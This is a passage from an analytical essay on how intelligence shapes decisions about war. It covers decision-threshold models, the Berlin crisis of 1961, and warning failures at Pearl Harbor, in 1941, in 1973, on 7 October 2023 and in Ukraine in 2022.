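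Johnson also chose whom he listened to. Kennedy had asked many people for their views on foreign policy, but Cooper, who worked for the White House, thought Johnson paid attention to those who told him he was right. Hubert Humphrey, the vice president, sent him a written warning against escalation in February 1965 and lost his place in the discussions. Johnson came to make many of the main decisions at a small White House lunch, usually on a Tuesday, where he went over bombing targets with Rusk, McNamara and his national security adviser. The CIA director did not attend regularly until mid-1967. The political scientist Tyler Jost, interviewed in ChinaTalk's *CCP Wartime Decisionmaking*, counts Johnson among leaders who cut themselves off from their own bureaucracies.

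It is hard to know how much this mattered. A president who invites only people who agree with him may have already made up his mind, in which case inviting more people would have changed little. Ball was heard and still lost the argument. But the intelligence panel of November 1964 never got a hearing, and having to answer, in front of colleagues, someone who can explain why the odds are poor might affect a president more than just knowing that they are.

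Johnson's decisions after Tet suggest that he could be persuaded. On 25 March 1968 a panel of elder statesmen known as the Wise Men, who had received an upbeat briefing in November, met to be briefed on the war again. A general told them that the enemy had suffered a crushing defeat. Arthur Goldberg, a former Supreme Court justice, compared the army's low count of enemy troops with its high count of enemy casualties, found that almost no troops would be left, and asked, "Who, then, are we fighting?" Philip Habib of the State Department told them that the war could not be won under present circumstances. Carver also briefed them, and he briefed Johnson two days later. On 31 March Johnson cut back the bombing, offered talks and announced that he would not run for re-election.

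Carver thought that the CIA's studies of the bombing had also contributed to the decision, and McNamara had read such studies closely before he turned against the war. But between the November and March briefings, the Tet Offensive had shocked the public, Westmoreland had asked for another 206,000 men, and an anti-war candidate had won 42% of the vote in the New Hampshire primary. Since 1964, analysts had been writing much of what the Wise Men heard in March, so these events probably did more than the briefings to change Johnson's mind.

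## The view that better information can make leaders bolder

If Johnson was willing to escalate at any chance of success above one in five, analysts' estimate of one in three would not have dissuaded him. Reports matter more when a leader's own estimate is close to the point where he would change his mind, and they can lead him either to escalate or to hold back.

### The decision threshold

The ruler who wanted his neighbour's province had a decision threshold of 60%. In general, a leader who gains G from a successful attack, loses L from a failed one and gets 0 by staying at peace has a threshold of L/(G + L). If G and L are both 10, the threshold is 50%, so he attacks whenever he thinks he will probably win.

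One such leader initially puts his chance of winning at 40%, so he does not attack. His intelligence service then offers a report that is equally likely to move his estimate to 70% or 10%. (The two figures must average 40%, because if he expected the report to raise his estimate on average, he should have raised it already.) At 70% he attacks, which is worth 7 − 3 = 4 to him. At 10% he stays at home, as he would have without the report. The report therefore raises his expected gain from 0 to 2 and the chance of war from zero to 50%.

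Another leader starts at 60% and always attacks, for an expected gain of 6 − 4 = 2. A report that moves him to 90% or 30% stops half of his attacks. The remaining attacks are worth 8 each, so his expected gain rises to 4.

| Starting estimate | Information he receives | How often he attacks | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | None | Never | 0 |
| 40% | A report that moves him to 70% or 10% | 50% | 2 |
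| 40% | Certain knowledge of the outcome | 40% | 4 |
| 60% | None | Always | 2 |
| 60% | A report that moves him to 90% or 30% | 50% | 4 |
| 60% | Certain knowledge of the outcome | 60% | 6 |

Both leaders gain from the information, but its effect on peace depends on whether they started above or below their threshold for attacking. Most governments are not about to attack anyone, so most leaders start below their thresholds, where information can only make an attack more likely. But most of them are so far below that no honest report would change their minds. The effect on the world depends on how many leaders are just below their thresholds and how many are above them, and nobody has a good count of either.

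The calculation also assumes that leaders' first estimates are right on average. If leaders are usually too optimistic before wars, as Van Evera found, accurate reports will lower their estimates more often than they raise them, which favours peace. But reports favour war if leaders believe only good news. A leader whose estimate is 60%, and who accepts a report of 90% but dismisses one of 30%, attacks every time. A leader at 40% with the same habit still attacks half the time.

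### Information in a bargain

The rival does nothing in this model, although a real rival might make concessions. Fey (2015), in *Learning to Fight*, added information to the kind of bargaining that Fearon described. Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 100 and a war would cost each of them 10. B knows A's true chance of winning, but to A every chance from 0 to 100% seems equally likely. A's best demand is 90. B fights whenever A's true chance is below 80%, so the risk of war is 80%. (It is this high because A knows almost nothing.)

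A then receives one rough signal, such as a spy's report, which is more likely to be good news the stronger A really is. After bad news, A cuts its demand to 70, and B fights only if A's true chance is below 60%. But A is now probably weak, so the risk of war rises to 84%, even though A is better informed and demands less. After good news, A raises its demand to about 92 and the risk falls to 67%.

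Good and bad news are equally likely, so the average risk falls from 80% to about 76%. Fey stresses the cases in which information raises the risk, and he finds some conditions in which a long series of signals will almost certainly raise it. But in his formulas, a single signal lowers the average risk whenever the two sides' combined losses from a war would be less than half the value of the prize. The model is therefore good evidence that information can cause a war, but it gives only weak support to the idea that this is the usual effect.

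Fey also describes an earlier model by Arena and Wolford (2012), in which a government chooses how much to spend on weapons and how much on intelligence. Buying intelligence can be rational for the government even though what it learns may make war more likely than if it had not spied.

Governments also spend money to learn about their own strength, for instance by holding secret exercises. In *Learning When to Fight*, Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa (2026) modelled a state that can pay to find out its strength before it receives an offer. Suppose, to simplify, that war is equally likely to be worth 50 or 30 to this state. If the state doesn't know which, it will accept an offer of 40. If it learns that war is worth 50, it will refuse that offer and fight. But learning can also prevent a war. If the offer is only 32, the state will fight if it doesn't know what war is worth, but accept if it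 has learned that war is worth 30.

In the full model, war is most likely when learning is moderately expensive. If learning costs too much, nobody learns and the two sides settle. If it is cheap, the side making the offer can assume that its rival has learned and choose its offer accordingly. When the cost is moderate, that side cannot tell whether its rival has learned, so it may make an offer that suits the wrong case.

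### Finding the enemy's missiles

A leader can learn from a report on the balance of forces how likely an attack is to succeed. A report on where the targets are can also make the attack more likely to succeed. Suppose an enemy has ten nuclear missiles, and an attacker can destroy any missile he has located 98% of the time. While one site remains hidden, he has no chance of destroying all ten. If he finds it, his chance rises to about 82% (0.98¹⁰). If the search fails, he is no worse off than before, so the chance of good news is not offset by a chance of bad news.

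Even an 82% chance of success should be too low for many leaders. If a successful strike is a gain of 10 and retaliation is a loss of 1,000, a leader should strike only if the chance of success is above 99%. But this threshold assumes that waiting is safe. If he thinks there is a chance *w* that the enemy will strike first, also a loss of 1,000, the threshold falls to (1,000 − 1,000*w*)/1,010. If he puts that chance at one in five, the threshold is 79%, and he strikes. Intelligence that the enemy is not preparing to attack would raise the threshold again, so good reports on intentions can offset the effect of good reports on targets.

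The case for a preventive strike, meant to stop a rival from getting a bomb at all, also depends on whether the rival is building one. Biran, Ma and Tauman (2019) modelled a strong state that receives an unreliable signal about whether a weaker rival is building a bomb and must decide whether to attack. The rival can open its facilities to inspection or try to jam the signal. In their model, better jamming technology leaves the weaker state worse off and makes it more likely to allow inspections. Here too, the effect of good intelligence depends on how suspicious the government already is. Learning that there is no weapon could stop a government that was ready to bomb, while learning that there is one could lead a government that was only uneasy to attack.

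### The Berlin crisis of 1961

In June 1961 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, demanded that the West agree by December to a German settlement that would make West Berlin neutral. The American plan for nuclear war would have sent thousands of weapons against the Soviet Union, China and the Soviet allies in Eastern Europe, even if China was not fighting. Satellite pictures were by then disproving the supposed missile gap. The American Prospect (1994) reports that an estimate later that year found only four Soviet intercontinental missiles in place, all at one test site, when the United States had 185.

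Carl Kaysen, a White House aide, and Harry Rowen of the Defense Department sketched a much smaller surprise attack on Soviet missiles and bomber bases, which would avoid cities as far as possible. In a 1986 interview for WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*, Kaysen said that an important reason for considering such a plan was that the United States had identified so few missile sites. The missiles also took a long time to fuel, so aircraft might reach them before launch.

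*New Documents from the Kennedy Administration* (Burr, 2001) includes Kaysen's paper of 5 September. On 20 September Kennedy met General Thomas Power, who commanded the American nuclear bombers and missiles. Power doubted that the Soviet force was so small and wanted to resume spy flights to look for more. He advised that if nuclear war was inevitable, the United States should strike first once it had located the main targets. Kennedy did not comment, but he asked how long the Soviets needed to launch. The answer, a week later, was five minutes to three hours, depending on how ready the crews and missiles were.

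Intelligence had made a first strike worth studying, but Kennedy never ordered one. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs preferred the existing war plan and tacitly rejected Kaysen's. Khrushchev dropped his deadline on 17 October. Four days later, in a speech Kennedy had approved, Deputy Defence Secretary Roswell Gilpatric described American nuclear superiority and hinted that Washington knew how few missiles the Soviets had. By then Kennedy was using the intelligence to discourage a Soviet attack.

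Kaysen said that he and Rowen had never thought it a good idea to carry out their plan. He was speaking 25 years later, but his other work at the time fits this account. He and Kennedy's science adviser used the lower estimates to argue, unsuccessfully, that the United States could make do with 500 or 600 land-based missiles instead of 1,000. Much of the danger also remained despite the lower estimates, because many other Soviet missiles could reach Western Europe. Some of Kaysen's colleagues objected that having a plan for a small strike would make one more likely. He saw some merit in this objection, but thought that having only a plan for an enormous strike was dangerous too.

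### Inspectors who might help an attacker

Governments may withhold information that would reassure an enemy because it could also help that enemy. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that inspectors must see enough to catch cheating, but not so much that the side that sent them would do better to attack. If catching cheating requires more access than the inspected state can safely allow, the two sides cannot reach an agreement.

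Their main example is Iraq after the Gulf War of 1991. Saddam Hussein had suspended his nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but he kept obstructing inspectors. He had reason to fear them, because the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him. The office that hid Iraq's weapons work also ran his personal security, and a thorough search of his palaces would have revealed how his guards protected him. Senior American officials took his obstruction as evidence that he was hiding weapons.

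Coe and Vaynman conclude that Iraq would have accepted full inspections, and there would have been no war in 2003, if it had not feared that inspections would reveal information useful to an attacker. They are probably too confident, since Saddam planned to restart his weapons programmes once sanctions ended and doubted that Washington would ever lift them. But they show how a state can invite an attack by hiding such information.

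Negotiators can sometimes separate the two kinds of information. During talks on the 1987 treaty that banned land-based intermediate-range missiles, the Americans devised a factory-exit sensor that could detect a banned missile without revealing the design of the permitted ones. But a state that discovers ordinary spying cannot be sure whether the spies only want information or are preparing an attack, as an essay in Engelsberg Ideas points out.

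### The strike on Iran's leaders

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, along with many senior officials. The CIA had tracked Iran's leaders for months, according to Ynet's *CIA tracked Khamenei, Iranian leaders for months before US-Israeli strike, source says*. The two governments had planned to attack at night but changed the time when they learned that the Iranian leaders would meet at a compound in Tehran on Saturday morning, according to The Irish Times' *How CIA intelligence enabled the strike that killed Iran’s supreme leader* (2026). Israeli officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the strike resulted from long monitoring of Khamenei's inner circle, not a single breakthrough.

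These accounts rely heavily on unnamed officials. They are good evidence that intelligence affected when the attack began, but weaker evidence that it affected the decision to attack, because Israel had been planning to kill Iran's leaders for months. Still, Israel could hardly have planned to kill them without expecting to find them, so years of successful spying may have made war look more attractive.

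*Missing Intelligence*, a commentary from the London defence institute RUSI, says that the United States and Israel dominated the intelligence side of the war, while American intelligence agencies seemed to have little influence on White House decisions. If that is right, the White House used intelligence more to decide how to attack than whether to. Good intelligence used this way emboldens leaders without restraining them much.

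### What happens when officials see numbers

Some intelligence officers worry that information can embolden leaders simply by looking precise. American analysts usually write "likely" instead of "65%", partly because they fear a number will seem more scientific than it is. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested this concern on 3,017 people recruited online and 407 national security professionals, most of them military officers.

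In the first of two experiments, participants read about a proposed hostage rescue, a drone strike or aid to local forces fighting insurgents. Some read the chances in words and others in percentages. In the hostage scenario, for example, analysts thought it "very likely", "likely" or an "even chance" that the hostages were at the suspected site, or put the chance at 80%, 65% or 50%. Participants then used seven-point scales to rate their support for acting and their support for waiting for more information.

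Numbers made the online participants more cautious. Their average support for acting fell by 0.45 points, with drops of 0.74 for the hostage rescue, 0.35 for the drone strike and 0.26 for the aid. In the main group of 208 professionals, support fell by only 0.10 points, which could easily be chance. The one clear drop among them, of 0.92 points, was in the hostage scenario with middling odds. A second group of 199 professionals saw only that version, and their support for acting fell from 5.33 to 4.52, while their support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11. The effect is fairly credible because it appeared in both groups, but the evidence for it among professionals comes from a single scenario.

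It is also unclear why numbers had this effect. People may think harder about risk when they see a percentage, or they may just dislike basing decisions on one. They could also read "likely" as meaning more than 65%, but an earlier review put the usual reading at 69%, which seems too close to 65% to explain much.

In the second experiment, participants estimated probabilities themselves for questions such as whether Russia's economy grew in 2014. Those who answered in percentages gave more extreme answers than those who chose from a list of phrases. Among the professionals, those who used percentages were also 14% less accurate by a standard score, although the better half of the forecasters did about equally well either way. An intelligence service that switches to numbers may therefore give leaders figures that make them more careful but are too confident.

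These results count against the fear that precise numbers make leaders more likely to act. They do not test the threshold argument, because both groups received the same information in different forms. Neither group learned, for example, where a missile was or that an enemy was weaker than expected. The participants also had nothing to lose. Friedman and colleagues point out that caution is not always right, since a hostage can die while leaders wait.

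### Evidence that would settle the question

The best evidence against the emboldening view is still Early and Gartzke's finding that serious disputes were less common even when only the potential attacker had reconnaissance satellites. But Gibilisco and colleagues give a reason to be careful with such comparisons. States choose what to learn, and a state that pays for satellites may differ from its neighbours in how much it fears or wants war. Researchers would learn more from changes that the leader did not choose, such as a satellite failing, a defector arriving, or an enemy replacing codes that the leader's government had been reading, as Russia was reading Austria-Hungary's in July 1914.

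In a study of fifteenth-century cannon that Gibilisco and colleagues describe, Tchaouchev (2025) found that conflict rose while rulers were unsure how well the new guns worked, and fell once battles had shown this. The finding supports the view that information brings peace, but everyone could see the result of a battle, while a spy's report usually stays with one side.

The average effect of information could also be misleading. If information stops some leaders from attacking and encourages others, the effects may cancel out. Fey thinks this may be why studies have found mixed results on whether battles help to end wars by revealing each side's strength. A better test would separate leaders who were already inclined to attack from those who were not. Historians would need to know what each leader, including those who stayed at peace, thought his chances were before and after a report, but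 few leaders write such estimates down.

An experiment could test whether better information makes leaders bolder. Researchers could ask officials to estimate their chance of success in an imagined crisis and say whether they would attack, then give half of them an additional accurate report. They could count how many officials switched to attacking and how many switched away from it. They could also vary whether the report covered the enemy's overall strength or the location of its missiles, and whether the enemy knew about the report. If better information mostly makes leaders bolder, more officials should switch to attacking than away from it, and the difference should be largest when the report covers missile locations and the enemy doesn't know about it.

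## Warnings before surprise attacks

Before five well-known attacks, on Pearl Harbor and the Soviet Union in 1941, on Israel in 1973 and 2023, and on Ukraine in 2022, someone had evidence of the coming attack, but the defenders were still badly prepared. If good information ever makes decisions safer, it should do so in cases like these, because a leader who is about to be attacked has every reason to want a warning and to act on it.

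### Signals and noise at Pearl Harbor

On 7 December 1941 Japanese carrier aircraft attacked the American Pacific Fleet at Pearl Harbor in Hawaii and killed about 2,400 people. American codebreakers had been reading Japan's diplomatic messages for over a year. In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), the historian Roberta Wohlstetter examined what they and others had learned. She called evidence that points to a particular danger a "signal" and the mass of irrelevant or misleading evidence around it "noise".

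In September 1941, Tokyo told its consulate in Honolulu to divide Pearl Harbor into five areas and report which ships lay in each. Japanese agents were also reporting on ships at Manila, Panama and Seattle, and officers in Washington took the message as another example of Japanese thoroughness. Nobody sent it to the commanders in Hawaii. After the attack, it looked like a request for help with a bombing plan.

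The American commanders at Pearl Harbor received a warning before Japan attacked on 7 December 1941. On 27 November the Navy Department sent a "war warning" to Admiral Husband Kimmel, who commanded the fleet. The department expected Japan to move within days, probably in South-East Asia, and Japan did attack there as well. General Walter Short, the army commander in Hawaii, got a similar message and prepared for sabotage. He parked his aircraft close together so that guards could watch them, which also made them easier to bomb. On the morning of the attack, a radar crew saw a large group of aircraft approaching about 50 minutes before the first bombs fell. The lieutenant on duty thought they were American bombers due from California and told the crew not to worry.

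Staying ready for an attack would have strained the forces in Hawaii. Kimmel had too few patrol planes to search in every direction for long, and he was saving them for the offensive he was supposed to launch if war came. The army there had already spent several weeks on alert in the summer of 1940, and no attack had followed.

Wohlstetter concluded that the Americans had plenty of relevant evidence but too much irrelevant evidence to recognise it. David Kahn, a historian of codebreaking, later objected that no intercepted message had mentioned an attack on Pearl Harbor. The details were in Japanese naval messages, which the Americans could barely read at the time, so better collection might have helped at least as much as better sorting.

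### Why disbelief can be reasonable

Even a good warning system can give mostly false warnings. Suppose that 1% of tense periods between two states end in an attack, and that analysts sound a warning in 90% of those periods and in 10% of the rest. Out of 1,000 tense periods, 10 end in an attack, and the analysts warn of 9 of them. They also sound 99 false alarms in the other 990. Only 9 of the 108 warnings, or about 8%, are correct, so a leader who dismissed every warning would be right about 92% of the time.

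He may still be making a mistake. If an alert would prevent the losses from a surprise attack, it is worthwhile at an 8% chance of attack whenever those losses are more than about twelve times as great as the alert's own expense and risks. Moving a few companies closer to a border easily meets this condition. Calling up a whole army may not, especially if the neighbour might take it for preparation to attack.

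An enemy can make warnings less believable by holding so many exercises that false alarms become common. A warning is much more believable if it is specific enough that it would rarely be given by mistake, or if an attack was already likely.

| Situation | Periods that end in attack | Attacks with a warning | Other periods with a warning | Chance of attack after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General warning | 1% | 90% | 10% | 8% |
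| General warning, enemy holds many exercises | 1% | 90% | 30% | 3% |
| Specific warning | 1% | 50% | 0.1% | 83% |
| General warning during a war | 30% | 90% | 10% | 79% |

A second general warning would raise the chance from 8% to 45%, but only if it were independent of the first. In practice, two reports often come from the same informant or the same rumour, and an enemy can plant a false story in several places.

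### Deception in 1941 and 1973

Stalin had more and better warnings than Kimmel. Germany attacked the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941 with more than three million men, far too many to hide. In *Codeword BARBAROSSA* (1973), Barton Whaley counted more than 80 warnings, from sources including Winston Churchill, the British prime minister, and spies in Berlin and Tokyo. Five days before the attack, Stalin's state security chief sent him a report in which an informant in the German air ministry said that preparations were complete. Stalin wrote an obscenity on it and called the informant a "disinformer".

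Some of Stalin's doubts were reasonable. Hitler would be starting a second war before he had finished the one with Britain. Churchill badly needed an ally, so he had a motive to invent a German threat. Informants had named earlier dates that passed without an attack. The Germans also spread stories that their troops near the Soviet border were there to train for an invasion of Britain, or to put pressure on Moscow before an ultimatum. Whaley thought this deception worked because it offered Stalin a clear but wrong explanation of the build-up. If so, Stalin's confidence in that explanation was a bigger problem than the noise Wohlstetter described.

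Stalin's officials encouraged him to doubt the warnings. In March 1941 Filipp Golikov, the head of military intelligence, passed on fairly accurate details of German planning but advised that talk of war that spring was probably British or German disinformation. Several of Golikov's predecessors had died in the purges, so he had a strong reason to agree with Stalin.

Stalin feared that full mobilisation would provoke the war he hoped to postpone while his army rearmed. When he finally let his generals alert the border districts, on the night of 21 June 1941, they also ordered the troops not to respond to provocations. Many units received the order after the bombing had begun. The Soviet air force lost about 1,200 aircraft on the first day, most of them on the ground, though scattering and hiding them a week earlier would have carried little risk of provoking Germany.

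Intelligence analysts were the main sceptics in 1973, when Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October, the Jewish holy day of Yom Kippur. Israeli military intelligence relied on a theory, which Israelis later called "the concept", that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike Israel's air bases, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. Good secret sources had once supported this theory. But in late 1972 the Egyptian president, Anwar Sadat, decided to fight a limited war without waiting for the weapons.

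Egypt had repeatedly massed troops by the Suez Canal for exercises. In the spring of 1973 Israel responded to one build-up with costly preparations for war, although Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, thought war unlikely. No war came, which made Zeira's judgment look better than it was. On 25 September King Hussein of Jordan secretly flew to Israel and told the prime minister, Golda Meir, that Syrian forces were in position to attack. On 5 October Zeira's analysts listed many alarming Egyptian preparations but still rated the likelihood of war as low.

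That night Ashraf Marwan, an Egyptian informant and son-in-law of the previous president, told the head of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, that the attack would come the next day. Meir ordered full mobilisation only a few hours before it began. Mobilising several days earlier would have taken much of the workforce away from their jobs a few weeks before an election, perhaps for another false alarm. Meir also refused to strike first because she feared losing American support if Israel seemed to have started the war.

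### The plan Israel had before 7 October

On 7 October 2023, fighters led by Hamas, the Islamist group that governed Gaza, broke into southern Israel, killed about 1,200 people and took about 250 hostages. Israel had known for years of Hamas's plan, which the Israeli army called "Jericho Wall". The Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, published the findings of its own inquiry in March 2025. According to the summary in Michigan Public's *What went wrong?* (2025), Israel had obtained one version of the plan in 2018 and another in 2022, but the service had not treated it as a realistic threat.

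The army's inquiry, released a few days earlier, looked at why. An 11-day war in May 2021 had encouraged Hamas, but Israeli leaders seem to have believed that the war had hurt it badly and that Hamas now wanted calm and economic development. Krämer (2025), in *IDF admits grave failures ahead of October 7 Hamas attacks*, reports that the investigators found no discussion of the question "what if we're wrong?"

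Many of the people who might have asked that question did not know about the plan. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu first heard of it in 2018, according to ynet's *'Jericho Wall'*, but Herzi Halevi, the army's chief of staff in 2023 and a former head of military intelligence, has said he learned of it only after the war began. The army's head of operations was never briefed on it either, according to ynet's *IDF operations chief left in the dark on Hamas’ Oct. 7 plan*. Some senior officers who saw the 2022 version did not know about the 2018 one, so they could not tell that Hamas had been working on the idea for years.

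Most of the senior officers who discussed the plan thought it described the force Hamas hoped to build someday. The army's Southern Command had prepared for a worst case of several dozen attackers crossing at six to eight places, a far smaller attack than Hamas planned. A November 2022 conference summary spent one of its roughly 60 pages on the possibility of a mass assault above ground. Most intelligence resources for Gaza were focused on its rockets.

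A few junior analysts disagreed. One, a sergeant in Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, told the intelligence officer of the Gaza Division, which guarded the border, that Hamas was preparing for a raid and could carry out the plan. He called it a "completely imaginary scenario", according to The Jerusalem Post's *High Court clears publication of identity of Gaza Division intelligence officer*. When she contacted the division again in late September 2023, he postponed the discussion until after the Sukkot holiday, which ended as the attack began.

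Hanauer and Connell (2024), in *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views*, quote an email in which she warned, "It is no longer a plan only on paper." They mainly blame civilian leaders, who prioritized other threats, and senior officers who would not listen to junior analysts and the women who watched the border. They wrote before the official inquiries, but later evidence mostly supports their account.

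That September the army also set up red teams, groups meant to challenge the prevailing view. At the end of the month they largely agreed with that view. They were due to submit more conclusions in November.

The final signs before Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023 were ambiguous. At 1 a.m. that day, the Shin Bet reported that Hamas was making emergency preparations but did not seem to want an escalation. Hamas members had also been switching on 45 SIM cards since the evening of 5 October, but officers dismissed this because they had seen a similar number at the same time a year earlier. At 3:03 a.m. the Shin Bet told the other security services that the activity might mean an attack, and at 4:30 its chief briefed his deputies and a team went south. The attack began about two hours later.

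After a false alarm the year before, Israeli officials could reasonably doubt that the SIM cards meant war, but doing so little about them was much less reasonable. Putting the border garrison on full alert for one night would have required very little compared with calling up Israel's reserves in 1973. The main drawback might have been showing Hamas that Israel was watching its phones.

### What the Israeli inquiries could not examine

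In November 2025 a panel of experts under Sami Turgeman, a retired general, finished reviewing 25 of the army's investigations. Israel National News reported the panel's finding that army units already held good information, which could have led to an alert and a significant response if it had been analysed professionally. The panel concluded that a lack of intelligence had not caused the surprise. That seems right about Hamas's plan but less so about the timing of the attack. The Shin Bet had few informants in Gaza after Hamas exposed an Israeli operation there in 2018. Hamas also came close to attacking at least twice in 2022 and 2023 without the Israelis noticing. The first time, in April 2022, the army did not yet have the detailed version of the plan.

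Turgeman's panel also found that the army had not properly investigated its own handling of "Jericho Wall". The chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, assigned that investigation to a second panel led by another retired general, Roni Numa. In July 2026 Numa said he was still trying to find out why the army had failed to understand plans that had lain "at our doorstep" for nearly a decade. Israel National News' *October 7th massacre* (2026) reports that he was shocked that some people in the units had thought speech-to-text software could replace listeners who knew Arabic and the culture. Numa's panel had published no result by early December 2026.

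Neither panel could investigate the government. Turgeman's did not examine dealings between the army and politicians, and Numa's can examine only military officials. The agencies were also investigating themselves, and they had reasons to blame someone else. The Shin Bet partly blamed the policy of letting Qatar send money to Gaza to keep it calm, and Netanyahu's office complained that the Shin Bet's chief had not woken Netanyahu that night. When Zamir appointed Numa, The Jerusalem Post noted that Zamir had earlier led Southern Command.

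On 25 November 2026 Israel's parliament voted 65 to 50 for a bill to set up an independent state commission on the October 7 attack, according to The Straits Times' *Israeli opposition advances October 7 attack probe opposed by Netanyahu* (2026). The bill must pass three more votes. For now, the evidence about what sergeants told colonels is much better than the evidence about what the prime minister knew and did.

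Hamas's leaders were also warned. Raad Saad, who had turned their idea for an attack into a detailed plan, opposed carrying it out because he expected Israel's response to devastate Gaza and bring down Hamas. Yahya Sinwar, who led Hamas in Gaza, and Mohammed Deif, its military commander, removed him from his post. Israel's assault has devastated Gaza, as Saad expected, and killed more than 74,000 Palestinians.

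### The invasion of Ukraine in 2022

American and British intelligence about Russia's plans for Ukraine reached presidents and prime ministers months before the invasion. The fullest account, The Guardian's *A war foretold* (2026, reprinted in Taipei Times), draws on interviews with more than 100 officials and other insiders. Many spoke anonymously, four years later, and those who had been right had an obvious interest in talking. But American officials made much of the warning public at the time, so nobody can have invented it afterwards.

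The evidence included satellite pictures of Russian troops on the border and intercepted military messages. The messages did not mention an invasion, but some described actions that would make little sense without one. In early January 2022 the Americans learned that Russia planned to attack from several directions, land troops at an airport outside Kyiv and assassinate Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky.

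The CIA and MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, sent memos to Kyiv in late October 2021. In November the American director of national intelligence briefed the intelligence chiefs of the NATO countries, most of whom were sceptical. The CIA's director, William Burns, flew to Kyiv in January 2022 to warn Zelensky in person. A week later Zelensky told Ukrainians in a video not to listen to people predicting war.

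Zelensky feared that talk of invasion would cause a panic, wreck the economy and bring down the state before any Russian soldier crossed the border. He suspected that Putin wanted this. The danger was real, but it was a better reason to avoid public alarm than to avoid preparing in private. Some of his military and intelligence officials eventually made limited preparations without telling him.

French and German intelligence officers thought Russia's build-up was a bluff. A similar one in the spring of 2021 had ended with Russia announcing that its exercises were over. The officers also remembered the bad intelligence that the United States had used to justify invading Iraq in 2003. That made it hard to accept American reports on trust, and the Americans often hid the origin of their most sensitive ones. One European foreign minister recalled them saying, "You have to take our word for it."

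The sceptics' best argument was that Russia's force was far too small to hold Ukraine if even a tenth of the population resisted. Polish intelligence officers saw that the troops in Belarus, the closest to Kyiv, were mostly new recruits who lacked fuel, ammunition and training. These observations were accurate, and the advance on Kyiv failed. But the Europeans wrongly assumed that Putin had made the same calculation. A British defence intelligence official said that they began by asking why he would invade, while the British asked why he wouldn't.

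The CIA and MI6 made the opposite mistake, foreseeing the invasion but expecting a quick Russian victory. That expectation did harm, because the Pentagon firmly refused when Ukraine's defence minister asked for more and better weapons in November 2021. He compared Ukraine to a neighbour with three days to live, who gets pity but no expensive medicine. If the Americans had combined what they knew of Putin's plans with the Europeans' low opinion of his army, they would have had a much stronger case for arming Ukraine early.

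RUSI's *Ukraine and Intelligence Prebuttal* concludes that Western agencies did what they were supposed to do, because they warned policymakers, who passed the warning on. That is a fair judgment of the warning, but it is too generous about the estimate of how the war would go.

### Betts on inevitable failure, and the case of Midway

Richard Betts mostly blamed leaders for the worst intelligence failures, and he also argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that such failures are inevitable. Evidence before an attack is nearly always ambiguous, so people have to interpret it using what they already believe. Those beliefs are usually right, but an attacker can exploit the cases where they are wrong.

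Betts thought each of the usual remedies created a new problem. If analysts warn more readily, they will miss fewer attacks but raise more false alarms, and leaders will stop listening. If an agency appoints a devil's advocate, someone whose job is to argue against the prevailing view, colleagues soon treat the objections as routine. He favoured modest reforms, along with policies that could withstand a surprise attack. Israel's experience supports him, since its military intelligence directorate set up a devil's advocate unit after 1973 and the army still misjudged Hamas in 2023.

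Erik Dahl, a former American naval intelligence officer, is more hopeful. In *Why Won't They Listen?* (2013), he compares Pearl Harbor with the Battle of Midway, which the same fleet fought six months later with the same chief intelligence officer, Edwin Layton. Five days before the attack on Pearl Harbor, Layton told Kimmel that he did not know where Japan's main carriers were. Kimmel asked whether they could be rounding Diamond Head, a headland a few miles from the base, without Layton knowing, but he still did not order wider air searches.

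By May 1942 codebreakers in Hawaii under Joseph Rochefort could read parts of the Japanese naval code. They found preparations for a large attack on a place the Japanese called "AF". Rochefort thought this was Midway, an American island base north-west of Hawaii, but some officers in Washington disagreed. His team arranged for Midway to broadcast, without encryption, that it was short of fresh water. The Americans soon decoded a Japanese message saying that "AF" was short of water.

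Admiral Chester Nimitz, who had replaced Kimmel, pressed Layton for an exact forecast. Layton predicted that the carriers would approach from the north-west on the morning of 4 June and that the Americans would sight them about 175 miles from Midway. Nimitz later told him that he was off by only about five miles and five minutes. Nimitz had sent all three of his available carriers to wait for the Japanese, and their aircraft sank four Japanese carriers, while the Americans lost one.

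Dahl emphasizes that the warning before Midway was much more specific than anything Kimmel had received, and that Nimitz was receptive to it. He says receptivity depends on whether leaders take the threat seriously and trust intelligence to be useful. Nimitz had good reason to trust it, because his codebreakers had just helped him meet the Japanese in the Coral Sea.

Midway was also an easier case. The United States was already at war, so an attack somewhere was likely, and Nimitz could move his carriers without risking a war or calling up civilians. In the made-up figures above, a specific warning brings the chance of attack to about 80%, and so does a general warning in wartime. Nimitz had a specific warning and was already at war, so we cannot tell from the comparison with Pearl Harbor how much each contributed.

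Specific information is not enough by itself either. Stalin received a warning that gave the correct month of the attack, and Zelensky heard which airport the Russians would use. Both had political reasons to doubt the warnings and little trust in the people giving them. Betts is surely right that some warnings will always fail, but Dahl's comparison suggests that governments can reduce the number.

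Rochefort's false report of a water shortage at Midway also gave the doubters a test that could have proved him wrong. Israeli officers could have set a similar test by agreeing in advance which of Hamas's preparations would show that "Jericho Wall" was a real plan, and raising the alert when they saw those preparations. Southern Command began serious work on monitoring the plan only in the last months before the attack.

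## July 1914: too many messages, too little time

The governments of Europe in 1914 had far less time than Israel's Southern Command, which had years to study Hamas's plan. They went from an Austrian ultimatum to a general war in twelve days, while telegrams arrived faster and faster. One explanation of the war is that leaders had more information than they could use and too little time to think about it.

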